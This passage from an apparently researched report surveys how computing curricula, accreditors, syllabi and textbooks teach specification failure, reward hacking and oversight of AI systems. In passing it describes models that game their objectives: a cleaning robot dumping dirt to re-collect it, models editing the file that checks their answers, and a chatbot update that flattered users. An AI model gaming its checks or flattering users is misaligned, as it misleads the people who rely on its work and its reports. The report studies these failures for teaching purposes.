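The third objection applies to both kinds of teaching. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argues that technology ethics focuses on the decisions of individual engineers, who typically have little power over company strategy. Executives can keep engineers from knowing what a project is for. Engineers who find out and protest often resign or lose their jobs while the company carries on. Professional societies cannot meaningfully punish members who break their codes. Green quotes a senior researcher at a technology company who says that if an ethics process is just a roadblock, "people literally will not do it, because they do not have to".

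Green also argues that ethics can do harm by helping companies avoid regulation, a practice critics call ethics-washing. The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, of whom four were ethicists. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, and industry representatives had them removed. A company could use alignment training in the same way, by advertising its well-taught engineers instead of accepting outside checks.

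Susan Silbey, then chair of the MIT faculty, made a related case in *How Not to Teach Ethics* (MIT Faculty Newsletter, 2018). Americans have responded to professional scandals since the nineteenth century by calling for ethics training, yet the scandals have continued. Silbey blames the assumption that misconduct comes from a few bad individuals. She draws on the sociologist Edwin Sutherland to argue that people learn misconduct as they learn everything else, from those around them. Engineers copy what they see their colleagues rewarded for, so a lecture on bad objectives may stop influencing them once they take a first job where everyone gets promoted for raising the metric.

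Green and Silbey are writing about ethics, and alignment differs because companies can have a commercial reason to fix some kinds of misalignment. A company that sells coding agents, for example, will lose customers if the agents fake their work. Green and Silbey's argument applies much better to a company that earns money from clicks, which has less reason to discover that clicks are the wrong objective.

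Rules can change those incentives, but somebody has to apply them. According to Weuts and colleagues, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, log-keeping and human oversight. Suppose a similar rule covers the cleaning robot, and its owner appoints an overseer who reads the dirt counter each evening, sees 100 and signs the form. This meets the requirements for logs and human oversight, but the floor is still dirty. For the rule to work, the person who writes the oversight plan must know that the overseer needs a measure separate from the reward.

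Informed staff matter in Green's account too. He credits the most notable improvements to collective action by activists, tech workers, journalists and scholars, and workers have to recognise a bad objective before they can organise against it. Google withdrew from Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the US military, because of its employees' ethical concerns. A few years later, however, it was aggressively seeking new defence contracts.

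Neither Green nor Silbey wants to abolish the teaching. Green considers moral philosophy essential to improving technology, and Silbey wants students to learn how laboratories, funding and rewards shape conduct. A contributor to an MIT News article on ethics and computing likewise said many of the problems need systemic change, but the article still recommended that philosophers teach in MIT's new computing college. In another MIT News article, educators who treat ethics as a set of practical skills argued that students can't make things responsibly unless they know how.

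This reply supports training some people well, but it doesn't show that everyone needs that training. A law might work with a few thousand qualified auditors and many more engineers who follow their instructions.

### What would settle it

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

- Is alignment a distinct body of knowledge? Gilbert says no. The difference between losing a skill and using it for the wrong goal suggests that at least a small part of it is distinct from ordinary machine learning, though that part may fit into existing courses. The more of it there is, the better the case for dedicated ones.

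- How much of it do courses teach, and to whom? Ng's slides are from one course at one university. If most core courses contain something like them, Russell's complaint is mainly about emphasis. If students meet the idea only in electives, he is right about what most of them miss.

- What changed practice in older engineering fields? Russell admires civil engineers for treating safety as part of the job, but education may have had less to do with that than licensure, liability or the memory of collapsed bridges. Silbey mentions a 2017 article on bridge failures that called for engineering schools to do more to prepare students for ethical challenges, so even the model profession has not finished the work.

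- Does instruction change conduct? Silbey takes the long run of scandals as evidence that the standard teaching fails. But nobody knows how many scandals there would have been without it. Finding out would require comparing engineers who had the teaching with similar engineers who did not, and watching what they do at work as well as what they write in an exam.

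## What curriculum guidelines and degree programmes require

Professional societies publish model curricula that recommend topics and teaching hours, but universities are free to ignore them. A university that wants its computing degree accredited must meet the accreditor's published criteria. Departments choose the courses and decide which are required. The best-known model curriculum and the main US accreditor of computing degrees both call for ethics teaching, but neither calls for a lesson on systems that pursue the wrong objective.

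### The AI chapter of CS2023

Roughly every ten years, two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, recommend what an undergraduate computer science degree should contain. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined them for the current edition, CS2023. *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj et al., 2024) divides the subject into 17 areas. Every graduate should know the topics in the "CS Core". The "KA Core" (for "knowledge area") is for students who study an area in depth, and everything else is optional.

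*Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* (Eaton and Epstein, 2024) reports that universities and colleges worldwide use these guidelines. These institutions may do little more than consult them, however. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (*Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, 2026) could not find documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. CS2023 is therefore better evidence of what a group of experts thought essential in 2023 than of what students learn.

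AI gets 12 of the 270 CS Core hours. The AI chapter, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Eaton, Dodds and colleagues, 2024), gives four of the 12 to machine learning and three to applications and societal impact. No topic in the chapter clearly describes a system that does well on a badly chosen objective, and the table lists the closest ones. The words "alignment", "reward" and "safety" do not appear either, though that is weak evidence by itself, since Ng taught much of the substance without them.

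| Topic in the chapter | Who should study it | What the lecturer could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified or ill-posed problems | Every graduate | Problems with a clear but wrong objective |
| Bias and unintended consequences | Every graduate | Consequences that come from the objective, not the data |
| Human autonomy and oversight | Every graduate | How anyone would check or stop a system |
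| Objective functions | Students of AI in depth | Where the objective comes from |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour) | Optional | Why a designer might not trust a handwritten reward |
| Human oversight and control of robots | Optional | Why a robot might have an incentive to resist |

The first row comes closest to alignment. Turning "keep the room clean" into an AI problem requires choosing what to measure, and a good lecturer could show why the amount of dirt collected is a bad measure. But in mathematics, "ill-posed" can also mean that a problem has no unique or stable solution, and a lecturer who explained only that would still follow the guidelines.

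The CS Core also omits the objective function, where a lesson on bad objectives would normally start. That concept first appears in the KA Core. In the CS Core, students learn how a simple method such as linear regression works "without going into mathematical or optimization details", and reinforcement learning is included only as one of the main types of machine learning. Every graduate should learn to test a model on held-out data, but such a test would not reveal the flaw in the cleaning robot's objective.

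The chapter's suggested machine learning course allows more time, but its emphasis is similar. Four of its 44 hours cover applications and societal impact, and it is meant to teach students to spot and correct for biased data and other causes of error. That aim doesn't cover the cleaning robot example, because the robot has no biased data and its dirt counter makes no errors.

At least one committee member knew the problem well. Peter Norvig, who helped to write the chapter, had warned about the dirt-collecting robot in his 1995 textbook with Russell. The optional lists are much longer than the CS Core and include tabu search and PageRank, so lack of room doesn't explain why the topic is missing from them. It could explain why the topic is not in the CS Core, which Kumar and colleagues deliberately kept to a minimum.

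### How societal impact gained an hour

In October 2023 the committee asked members of AAAI and AI educators to comment on a late draft. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* records the main comments and the replies. One reviewer wanted more emphasis on ethics, and another wanted more on how generative models work. The committee answered both by raising the time for applications and societal impact from two hours to three in the CS Core and the KA Core, so the extra hour has to cover both ethics and generative models.

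Another reviewer complained that none of the 16 learning outcomes for machine learning mentioned ethics. The committee added one that asks students to describe ethical issues in the choice of data, preprocessing, algorithm and presentation of results, but it does not mention the choice of objective.

The committee also rejected a reviewer's request that students include ethical issues when they list the characteristics of an AI problem. It replied that the same abstract problem could arise in a video game or in real life, with very different ethical implications, so ethics belonged with the applications. This is a reasonable way to organise ethics, since a boat going in circles in a game harms nobody. It works less well for alignment, because the boat has the wrong objective even in the game, and students can't fully describe the problem without asking what the designer wanted the boat to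 do.

None of the recorded comments is about wrong objectives, though the report leaves out minor comments, so somebody may have raised the subject. Reviewers who pressed for a specific topic could get the curriculum changed. Two people argued for constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as Sudoku and timetabling. One of them searched the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and found 53 papers with the term in their titles, against one for beam search, which was already in the KA Core. The committee moved constraint satisfaction into the KA Core and added two hours for search.

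At the societies' usual pace, the next full revision will arrive in the early 2030s. Lecturers can update their courses before then, because Eaton, Dodds and colleagues expected the field to change quickly and advised them to consider teaching new advances.

### Society and ethics in the rest of the degree

CS2023 has a separate area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession. Its 11 units include privacy, intellectual property, sustainability, professional ethics, and the history and economics of computing. None has AI or safety in its title. The core topics in ACM's *SEP CS Core* include ethical theories, fallacies in argument, and professional codes. These might help an engineer decide whether to oppose a bad objective, but they would do little to help the engineer notice one.

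The 2001 guidelines gave safety a more visible place. Their chapter *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues* set aside two of its 16 core hours for a unit on the risks and liabilities of safety-critical systems, including historical examples of software risks. The 2023 edition has no unit of that name. Some of the material may have moved to the software engineering area, which has units on reliability, product requirements, and verification and validation. A lecturer could discuss bad objectives under product requirements, which covers how to find out what a system should do. But a machine learning student who took few software engineering courses might never hear that discussion.

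The 2023 edition does spread ethics across more of the curriculum. *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024) described a plan to put a unit on society and ethics in each of the 16 other areas. In the published edition, 12 of them have one, and software engineering is among the four that don't. The AI chapter recommends teaching ethics alongside technical methods instead of in a separate session, much as Gil and Selman advised in 2019. A lecturer who followed this advice could easily include the cleaning robot example when teaching reinforcement learning.

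### What accreditors ask for

ABET is the main US accreditor of computing degrees, and accreditation is voluntary. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), used for reviews in 2026–27, require degrees to cover security, privacy and the effects of computing on society. Graduates must also be able to make informed judgements based on legal and ethical principles. The additional criteria for computer science degrees do not mention AI, so a degree with no AI courses could be accredited.

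Another of ABET's requirements resembles the standard model that Russell criticises. Graduates must be able to design, implement and evaluate a solution "to meet a given set of computing requirements", which somebody else supplies. The criteria for data science degrees come closer to alignment. They call for graduates to use what they learn from data "to satisfy stakeholders' needs", which can differ from the written requirements.

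Degrees with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in their titles are due to get their own criteria. In October 2024 ABET put CSAB, the society that leads its work on computing degrees, in charge of these criteria. A draft from October 2025 listed "Ethics and responsible AI" among seven fundamental topics. In the July 2026 version, which appears in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), this became "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". A lecture on specification failure would fit under that heading, but a degree could meet the criterion with a lecture on copyright instead.

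The July version also requires graduates to be able to evaluate AI systems, whereas the earlier draft mentioned only designing and implementing them. This could matter more than the change to the ethics heading. Evaluation is how someone would notice that a robot is dumping its dirt, provided they check the room as well as the reward. The criteria do not specify what students should evaluate a system against. They require mathematics courses to cover optimisation, so students will learn to maximise an objective but may not learn to question it. ABET's computing delegates were due to take the final vote on 6 November 2026. If approved, the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027 (CSAB, 2026).

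A separate proposal would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the criteria for every computing degree. CSAB expects a final decision in autumn 2027. The proposal lists this among the techniques, skills and tools needed for computing practice, so the addition seems mainly about using AI rather than building it. It could still include alignment, since people who instruct coding agents also set objectives.

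Australia has tied its professional guidelines more closely to accreditation than the US has. *Social Issues and Professional Practice in Australian ICT Degrees* (2013), a blog post, says that the Australian Computer Society's body of knowledge was the basis for accrediting Australian university degrees. Adding a topic to such a document could put direct pressure on universities to teach it, whereas a US university can ignore a new topic in CS2023 unless ABET also requires it. The post is evidence of how the system worked in 2013, not of what Australian students now learn about AI.

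### What departments make students take

*Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026) examined 100 US computer science degrees, sampled at random to include small colleges as well as famous universities. It found that 55% required some computing ethics, either as a separate course or within other courses, though with a sample this small the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Coverage elsewhere may be no better. *Do I Have to Take This Class?*, a review of 250 computer science degrees worldwide, found that almost half of the universities offered no computing ethics course.

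Barkhuff and Zegura identify ABET accreditation as a major reason that programmes require ethics. If so, accreditors could probably get more departments to teach about objectives by asking for it. However, departments that already teach ethics may be more willing to apply for accreditation, which would explain some of the link between accreditation and ethics requirements.

Those figures cover computing ethics in general, whereas Muzny and colleagues looked at AI degrees. Their software searched the web for the pages of US computer science departments, and a language model picked out the likely ones. About a third of the links were wrong, so people checked the links and found the missing pages by hand. The language model then extracted each programme's type and required courses, and the researchers checked every programme type before publishing their map.

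The search covered 569 institutions, which produced 86% of US computer science graduates in 2023. By April 2026 they offered 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and 89 AI minors. Muzny and colleagues could analyse the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors.

| Required course | AI majors | AI minors |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78.2% |
| AI ethics or responsible AI | 37.9% | 24.1% |

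All 66 majors required at least one technical course, in general AI or machine learning, but only 25 required a course on AI ethics. Of the 87 minors, 21 required an AI ethics course.

The 37.9% figure is the share of AI majors that require a separate ethics course, not the share that teach alignment. Courses are classified by subject, and an AI ethics course may cover fairness and privacy without ever discussing a wrong objective. The figure also leaves out elective courses and ethics lessons inside technical courses, where CS2023 recommends putting them. A department that moved its ethics teaching from a separate course into its machine learning and reinforcement learning courses would no longer be counted, even if its students learned more about objectives as a result.

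The figures also cover few students. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that found only 19 US universities with AI bachelor's degrees as of 2023, and 104 graduates. The number of degrees has grown quickly since then, but many people who build AI systems studied computer science, statistics or another subject, or trained outside universities. For them, the content of an ordinary machine learning course matters more than the requirements of an AI major.

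## What machine learning syllabi contain

Several studies have counted how often computing courses cover ethics or safety, but none has a separate category for systems that pursue the wrong objective, so their figures give only a rough idea of how much room courses might have for a lesson on this problem. Individual courses' schedules and slides are more informative. They suggest that language-model courses now routinely teach students how to train a chatbot on human feedback, and that at least some lecturers warn them how this training can go wrong.

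### 3,395 syllabi from India

The largest count comes from India. In *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) reviewed the computing syllabi they could find online from the country's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions, as of June 2025. Of the 3,395 syllabi, 75 (2.21%) had substantive AI ethics content.

Most of the 75 courses spent very little time on AI ethics. About 45 (60%) had a single session on it and another 15 (20%) had two. Only about five were entirely about AI ethics.

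Safety and robustness appeared in 16% of the 75:

- 0.16 × 75 = 12 courses
- 12 ÷ 3,395 = 0.35% of all the syllabi

Even 12 is probably too high a count of courses that teach alignment, because the category also includes reliability and defence against attacks. But it leaves out "value misalignment", which Mittal and colleagues put in a category for generative AI, along with misinformation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a chatbot reads). Eight courses covered something in that category. If none of the eight was among the 12, the two categories together make 20 courses, or 0.6% of the total.

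The percentages are low partly because the 3,395 syllabi come from computer science in general, and a course on databases would not be expected to cover AI safety. Mittal and colleagues do not report how many of the courses were about AI. If one in five were, the 75 would be equivalent to about 11% of the AI courses.

The sample has other limits. Fewer than half of the 100 institutions published their curricula or detailed syllabi on their websites. For the rest, the researchers looked for the web pages of AI lecturers, and they suspect that the sample favours lecturers willing to share their materials. It includes no smaller or unranked colleges. The researchers also identified relevant courses by themes such as fairness, privacy and safety, so they could have missed a reinforcement learning lecturer who explained bad rewards as a purely technical matter.

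None of the 75 courses had a documented assessment specifically on AI ethics. Some may have included an ethics question in the final exam, but the syllabi rarely describe exam content. Still, the Indian syllabi offer no evidence that students practise finding or repairing a failure, even in the few courses that mention safety.

### From "if time allows" to a slot in week eight

The best-known American counts are from 2020, before ChatGPT. *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) examined 31 AI ethics courses and 20 technical courses in AI and machine learning, all at US universities. Most of the technical courses came from an earlier survey by Saltz and others of 186 courses at 20 leading computer science departments. Only 12% of the technical courses in that survey mentioned anything related to ethics, even on a generous reading.

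The 20 technical courses were therefore exceptions, and even they tended to treat ethics as an afterthought. Most covered it in the last two classes, and one listed it for discussion "if time allows". The usual subjects were bias, fairness and privacy, which lecturers may have taught as mathematical concepts.

Among the 31 ethics courses, 87% covered bias and 26% covered the future of AI, including superintelligence. A common example of bias was the Google photo program that labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Russell uses the same sort of mistake to teach about loss functions, but another lecturer might use it only to illustrate poor training data. Garrett and colleagues could not have told from a syllabus which of the two lessons was taught.

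A companion study, *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020), covered technology ethics more broadly. It used 115 syllabi that lecturers had contributed to a public collection, so it probably over-represents lecturers who are active on social media. According to Garrett and colleagues, "ethics" on these syllabi could mean privacy, moral theory or professional conduct.

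In *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) sorted the topics in 24 AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025, mainly to see whether they covered the environment.

| Kind of topic | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| Present-day applications and their problems | 127 |
| Practical principles, such as fairness and security | 93 |
| Foundations, such as ethical theories | 56 |
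| Possible futures, such as artificial general intelligence | 9 |

Only nine of the 285 topics were about possible futures, so speculation about superintelligence doesn't seem to be crowding other subjects out of AI ethics courses. Alignment may have been more common, because it also includes present-day problems, such as a robot that dumps dirt in order to collect it again. Hooper found the syllabi through Google searches, and 22 of the 24 came from universities with the highest level of research activity, so courses at other colleges may differ.

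Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, examined whether six courses connected harms to the technical choices that caused them. All six discussed harms such as bias and misinformation. A course on ethics in language processing connected them to choices about data, models and evaluation, while a course on social technology covered recommender systems and content moderation but did not always make that connection. The connection matters a great deal for alignment, because students in a course like the second could learn a lot about what recommender systems do to their users without ever asking what the systems maximise.

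Zare and colleagues describe these findings as early, and half of the six courses came from a single AI degree. They also excluded purely technical courses, which are the most relevant to this report.

A programme can cover ethics but omit more specific topics. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) reports that 29 of the 36 US health AI programmes it studied covered ethics, but only eight taught students about the origins or limitations of medical data. Lessons on wrong objectives might also be much less common than lessons on ethics.

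### Seven courses up close

Individual courses show more clearly what lecturers teach about objectives. Natural language processing courses are useful to examine because the subject is now largely about language models. Muzny and colleagues found that slightly more than a third of US AI majors require a course in it, and about as many require deep learning. The seven courses below cover these subjects as well as introductory machine learning and reinforcement learning. They are not a representative sample, since four are at Stanford, which publishes unusually detailed schedules.

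Stanford's *CS229* (2026) is a broad introduction to machine learning. Its public description for winter 2026 lists supervised and unsupervised learning, learning theory and reinforcement learning, but nothing on alignment or safety. Only people at Stanford can open the course documents. However, the description also includes "practical advice", and in 2020 Ng taught students to test for a wrong objective in slides titled *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. The course may still teach this under a heading that a keyword search would miss.

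Stanford's CS224N, on natural language processing, had a lecture on 29 January 2026 about post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. It covered RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. The five suggested readings were about how to do post-training and how well it works. A lecture on risks four weeks later had no listed readings, though most other lectures did. The last of the four assignments was due a week before the risks lecture, and the rest of the grade depended on a project and participation, so students could probably do well without learning anything from that lecture.

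In spring 2026, Stanford's CS336 had students build a language model from scratch. It is more specialised than the other courses and is meant for students who have already taken a machine learning course. One lecture covered RLHF and another covered training on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the last assignment, students used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about mathematics problems. An optional part of the assignment covered "safety alignment methods such as DPO".

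In Stanford (2025), the previous year's version of CS336, "alignment" also referred to a set of training methods. Three lectures had the word in their titles, all of them on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In 2026 only one did, and its subject was multimodality (handling images and other media as well as text). Stanford had mostly renamed the lectures, so searching the two schedules for "alignment" would exaggerate any drop in coverage.

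Sharma (2026) gave a guest lecture, *The Post-Training Frontier*, in Stanford's 2026 deep reinforcement learning course, CS224R. His slides describe RLHF as a way to align a model with people's implicit intent. Stanford's notes on the lecture, *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, list sensitivity to reward hacking among the drawbacks of RLHF and record a warning that learned rewards can be unreliable and that the resulting behaviour is hard to control.

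The other three courses also cover post-training:

- Georgia Tech's deep learning course, CS 7643, had a guest lecture by Park (2026), in *Post-Training of Large Language Models*. The agenda moves from fine-tuning on examples to RLHF, DPO and newer methods.

- At Linköping University in Sweden, the spring 2026 course on language models had a lecture by Heintz (2026), in *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, which starts from the difference between predicting text and helping users.

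- At the University of Toronto in Canada, the winter 2025 course CSC2541 had a slide on problems with RLHF. It listed misspecified objectives, hacking and the difficulty of oversight.

The table grades each course on a scale of absent, named, explained and practised. The grades are minimums. "Not listed" means the topic does not appear in the public schedule or description, and "no grade" means the evidence is inconclusive.

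| Course | Term | Covers human-feedback training | Specification failure | Reward hacking | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS229, machine learning | Winter 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Park, Georgia Tech CS 7643, deep learning | Spring 2026 | Yes | No grade | No grade | No grade |
| Sharma, Stanford CS224R, reinforcement learning | 2026 | Yes | Named | Named | No grade |
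| Stanford CS224N, natural language processing | Winter 2026 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Stanford CS336, language models | Spring 2026 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Heintz, Linköping, language models | Spring 2026 | Yes | Explained | No grade | No grade |
| University of Toronto CSC2541 | Winter 2025 | Yes | Named | Named | Named |

### Human feedback as the cure

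Linköping gets the highest grade in the table because Heintz introduces fine-tuning with a specification failure. A model trained only to continue text may respond to "What is the capital of Sweden?" with "What is the capital of Norway?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the internet. This response meets the training objective but doesn't give the user the answer they wanted. Heintz summarizes the problem in his slides as "Language modeling ≠ assisting users".

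It's an excellent example, and any lecturer who explains why chatbots need post-training is likely to use something similar. But it presents human feedback as the solution. Post-training replaces the first objective with another proxy, and students should ask the same question about that one. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would be a good second example.

Lecturers often use "align" to describe the purpose of post-training. In the Boston University lecture *Post-training*, Mueller and Gao (2026) say that it "aligns a trained model to be more helpful or better at following instructions". A lecture at Simon Fraser University in Canada, also called *Post-training* (SFU, 2026), is subtitled "Aligning to human preferences". Both are reasonable descriptions of what developers are trying to do, but a student who hears only this might think that running the procedure is enough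 to align a model.

*Ethics, Safety and Deployment* (2026), a lecture from another language processing course, likewise lists RLHF among the layers that keep a system safe. It also asks students whether they would release a system that is 92% accurate and makes things up 3% of the time. One of the answer choices is "Yes, but with human oversight", which leaves out the harder question of what the human would do. If the system answers 1,000 legal questions, about 30 answers will contain made-up claims, and an overseer who only reads the answers may find them all equally convincing. The exercise would be better if it also asked students how the overseer would find those 30.

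The notes on Sharma's lecture discuss failure, but they present reward hacking partly as a reason to consider DPO, which doesn't train a reward model. The notes point out that DPO still depends strongly on the quality of the preference data. If the people comparing answers prefer confident prose whether or not it is correct, DPO will also teach the chatbot to write that way. The notes also mention that RLHF has the advantage of letting developers keep sampling the current model's answers, have people label its latest failures, and train it again, which is a form of oversight.

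Toronto's slide covers more, listing 11 kinds of problem from a research paper on the limits of RLHF, though students may have learned little more than their names. An undated lecture from Oakland University in the US has five slides on reward hacking, which are part of a technical session on how developers score a model's answers rather than a separate safety session. They include Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), cases from advanced reasoning models, remedies and an interactive demonstration.

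Some lecturers clearly discuss why objectives fail when they teach human feedback in language-model courses. CS224N's schedule lists nothing on the subject, but Sharma adapted his slides from that course, so its lecture may well include similar warnings. The courses do seem to lack exercises on the problem. The public summary of CS336's last assignment describes training a model to earn a reward, but doesn't mention looking for ways the model could get the reward without doing the task properly. A small change to the assignment would add this. *Countdown-Code* let its models edit the file that checked their answers, and students could do the same with their own models and observe the results.

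Safety also still tends to come late in the term, though some courses now schedule it. At the University of Chicago, the 2026 language processing course covered post-training on 17 February and "Alignment and Safety" on 3 March, in the last class before students presented their projects. The University of Washington's *CSED 503, Spring 2026* (2026) paired safety with evaluation in week eight of ten and AI ethics with industry practice in week nine. A scheduled lecture is better than one given "if time allows", but by week eight students have usually chosen their projects, so a lecture on bad objectives comes too late to influence how they measure success.

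Lecturers also borrow heavily from one another. Heintz used slides from colleagues at Linköping, the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon, and Chicago adapted its course website from CS336's. The seven courses in the table are therefore not independent evidence of what the field teaches. A good slide on reward hacking in one widely copied lecture could also reach several universities within a year or two, much faster than a change to CS2023 would.

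### What a syllabus leaves out

Lecturers sometimes depart from their syllabi. Stanford labels the CS224N schedule tentative, and Washington reserved its final session for advanced topics or catching up. A scheduled topic may get only a few minutes if earlier material runs long.

It is also hard to tell from a syllabus what a lecturer emphasises. Georgia Tech (2026) tells students in its online machine learning course, CS 7641, that the lectures summarise the readings and stress the important points. Two lecturers could assign the same reading on reward design and stress different parts of it. Recordings would show this difference. CS336 puts its lectures on YouTube, so a researcher could search the transcripts for discussions of bad objectives, whatever terms the lecturer used. Exam questions would be better evidence, because they show what students had to learn.

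Many courses publish much less than CS336 does. Andrews and colleagues asked others for syllabi on fairness and ethics, received very few, and ended up with 24, partly because universities restrict access. If lecturers who care about a subject are more willing to publish their materials, counts of public syllabi will overstate how common the subject is.

Garrett and colleagues accept that a course can cover ethics without listing it, but they argue that listing it shows students that ethics is part of the technical work. The same is true of alignment. A student who hears about the boat on fire only as an amusing aside, in a course whose schedule and assignments deal only with raising scores, may reasonably conclude that alignment won't matter much in the job.

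A syllabus also does not show what the assigned books contain. More than 90% of the 75 Indian courses listed no dedicated materials on AI ethics and relied mainly on standard textbooks. These included Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the source of the dirt-collecting robot example. Some students may therefore have read about a system given the wrong objective, even if neither the syllabus nor the lecturer mentioned the problem.

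## What the textbooks say

The dirt-collecting robot from 1995 is still in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the fourth edition (2020) it appears in chapter 2, which defines rational behaviour, and most courses that use the book probably cover that chapter. Most other standard textbooks also warn somewhere that an objective can be wrong, but they differ in how likely students are to reach the warning and whether students have to do anything with it.

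### Russell and Norvig

The publisher lists "safe AI" among the new or expanded topics in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig. Apart from the robot in chapter 2, the global edition, which has over 1,000 pages, covers wrong objectives and related subjects mainly in these places:

- risks and benefits of AI, in the introduction (about 3 pages)
- unknown preferences, in a chapter on simple decisions (about 4 pages)
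- learning a reward from someone's behaviour, in the reinforcement learning chapter (about 3 pages)
- the ethics of AI, in the second-to-last chapter (about 19 pages)

The pages on unknown preferences include the off-switch argument, so the book treats oversight as a mathematical subject. But these pages are in the part about uncertainty, so a lecturer who assigns only the machine learning part, chapters 19 to 23, will skip them along with the ethics chapter.

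Those students will still read about learning a reward from behaviour. They will also read a practical section on developing machine learning systems, where Russell and Norvig say that a loss function should correlate with the developer's true goals but will usually differ from them. This is correct, but a student could read it without thinking of a robot that dumps its dirt so that it can clean it up again.

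The exercises are on a separate website, so students who use only the printed book won't have to work through any of this.

### Sutton and Barto on designing rewards

Andrew Barto, who complained that companies release AI systems without enough testing, wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. The second edition of their *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses the choice of reward in chapter 3 and again in the last chapter, more than 400 pages later.

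In chapter 3, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they think the agent should achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might take them even if doing so loses the game.

The usual values of chess pieces show how large the problem could be. A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so the opponent's pieces other than the king are worth 39. If the reward is the value of the captured pieces, a program that takes only the queen and then gives checkmate scores 9, while one that takes everything and then draws scores 39.

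In an exercise in the same chapter, a robot gets 1 point for escaping from a maze and nothing at any other time. The robot stops improving, and students have to say what went wrong and whether the designer told the robot what they wanted. Escaping in 10 steps and escaping in 10,000 steps both earn 1 point, so the robot gets no extra reward for escaping faster. If the designer instead subtracts 1 point for every step, the totals become −10 and −10,000. The original reward is a small specification failure, which students have to find without being told that it is one.

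The section "Designing Reward Signals" in Chapter 17 (pages 469 to 472) covers a problem that the chess advice creates. A program rewarded only for winning may play thousands of games before it wins one, and until then it has little to learn from. Designers are therefore tempted to add rewards for intermediate steps, such as taking pieces. Sutton and Barto warn that these extra rewards can lead the agent away from the real goal altogether.

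They prefer to leave the reward alone and give the agent a better starting guess about which situations lead to reward. A chess program, for example, could start with the estimate that having more pieces makes winning more likely. If the estimate is wrong in some positions, experience can correct it, because the program still earns its reward only by winning. If the designer instead rewards the program for taking pieces, experience won't correct the mistake, because taking pieces has become the goal.

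The section also covers what to do when nobody can write down a reward. The agent can copy an expert, or infer a reward from what the expert does. The second method, inverse reinforcement learning, never gives a unique answer, because a reward that is the same in every situation makes all behaviour equally good and so fits any expert.

Sutton and Barto write that designers often adjust the reward by trial and error until the results look acceptable. All eight teams in the study of self-driving cars did this. The section does not explain what to do about faults the designer cannot see, but the book's closing pages discuss the danger of agents finding unexpected ways to earn reward, and recommend adapting risk-management methods from control engineering.

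A student who has done the maze exercise could look at a simple reward and predict how an agent would exploit it. A student who has also read chapter 17 could suggest several repairs and say what is wrong with each. However, many students will never reach chapter 17. In its preface, *Reinforcement Learning* recommends the first ten chapters for a one-semester course, and a smaller selection that still includes all of chapter 3 for a broader course on AI or machine learning. Nearly every student should therefore read the chess warning and the maze exercise, which are in chapter 3, but the longer discussion in chapter 17 is optional.

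Lecturers can move the section from chapter 17 forward. In *Reward Engineering*, Hahsler gives it its own lecture in a reinforcement learning course at SMU, a university in Texas.

### Prince on value alignment

Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) has a similar chess example, but in the last of its 21 chapters, which is also available separately as *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023). The chapter covers bias, explainability, privacy, military uses, fraud and environmental damage. Its stated aim is to "start conversations", not to give advice on being more ethical.

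The chapter begins with value alignment, which it describes as hard because people struggle to define their values completely, turn those values into an objective, and make sure that the model learns to pursue it. An outer alignment problem is a mismatch between the loss function and the designer's real goal. The chapter's example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may draw many games instead of winning them.

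An inner alignment problem occurs when the loss function is right but the trained model still behaves in ways the designer did not intend. According to the chapter, this can happen because the training data is unrepresentative or because the training procedure fails to find the best solution. The cleaning robot that learned to head for doors would be an example of unrepresentative data.

The second cause makes the definition rather broad, since a model that is simply undertrained would count as misaligned. A student might conclude that more training is the answer. The chapter blurs the distinction Ngo and colleagues draw between incompetence and the competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

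*Deep Learning and Ethics*, however, covers whose values the system should have, a question that an engineer could easily miss in Sutton and Barto. In one discussion problem, students explain in what ways it is too vague to speak of aligning AI with "the values of humanity". In another, they restate Goodhart's law for AI, given that a loss function is only a proxy for what people want.

After this chapter, a student could explain why a loss function may not capture the designer's goal and could argue about who gets to choose that goal, but would know less about what to do next. The discussion of outer and inner alignment is only a few paragraphs long and includes no advice like Sutton and Barto's, which is to put a hunch into the agent's starting estimates rather than the reward.

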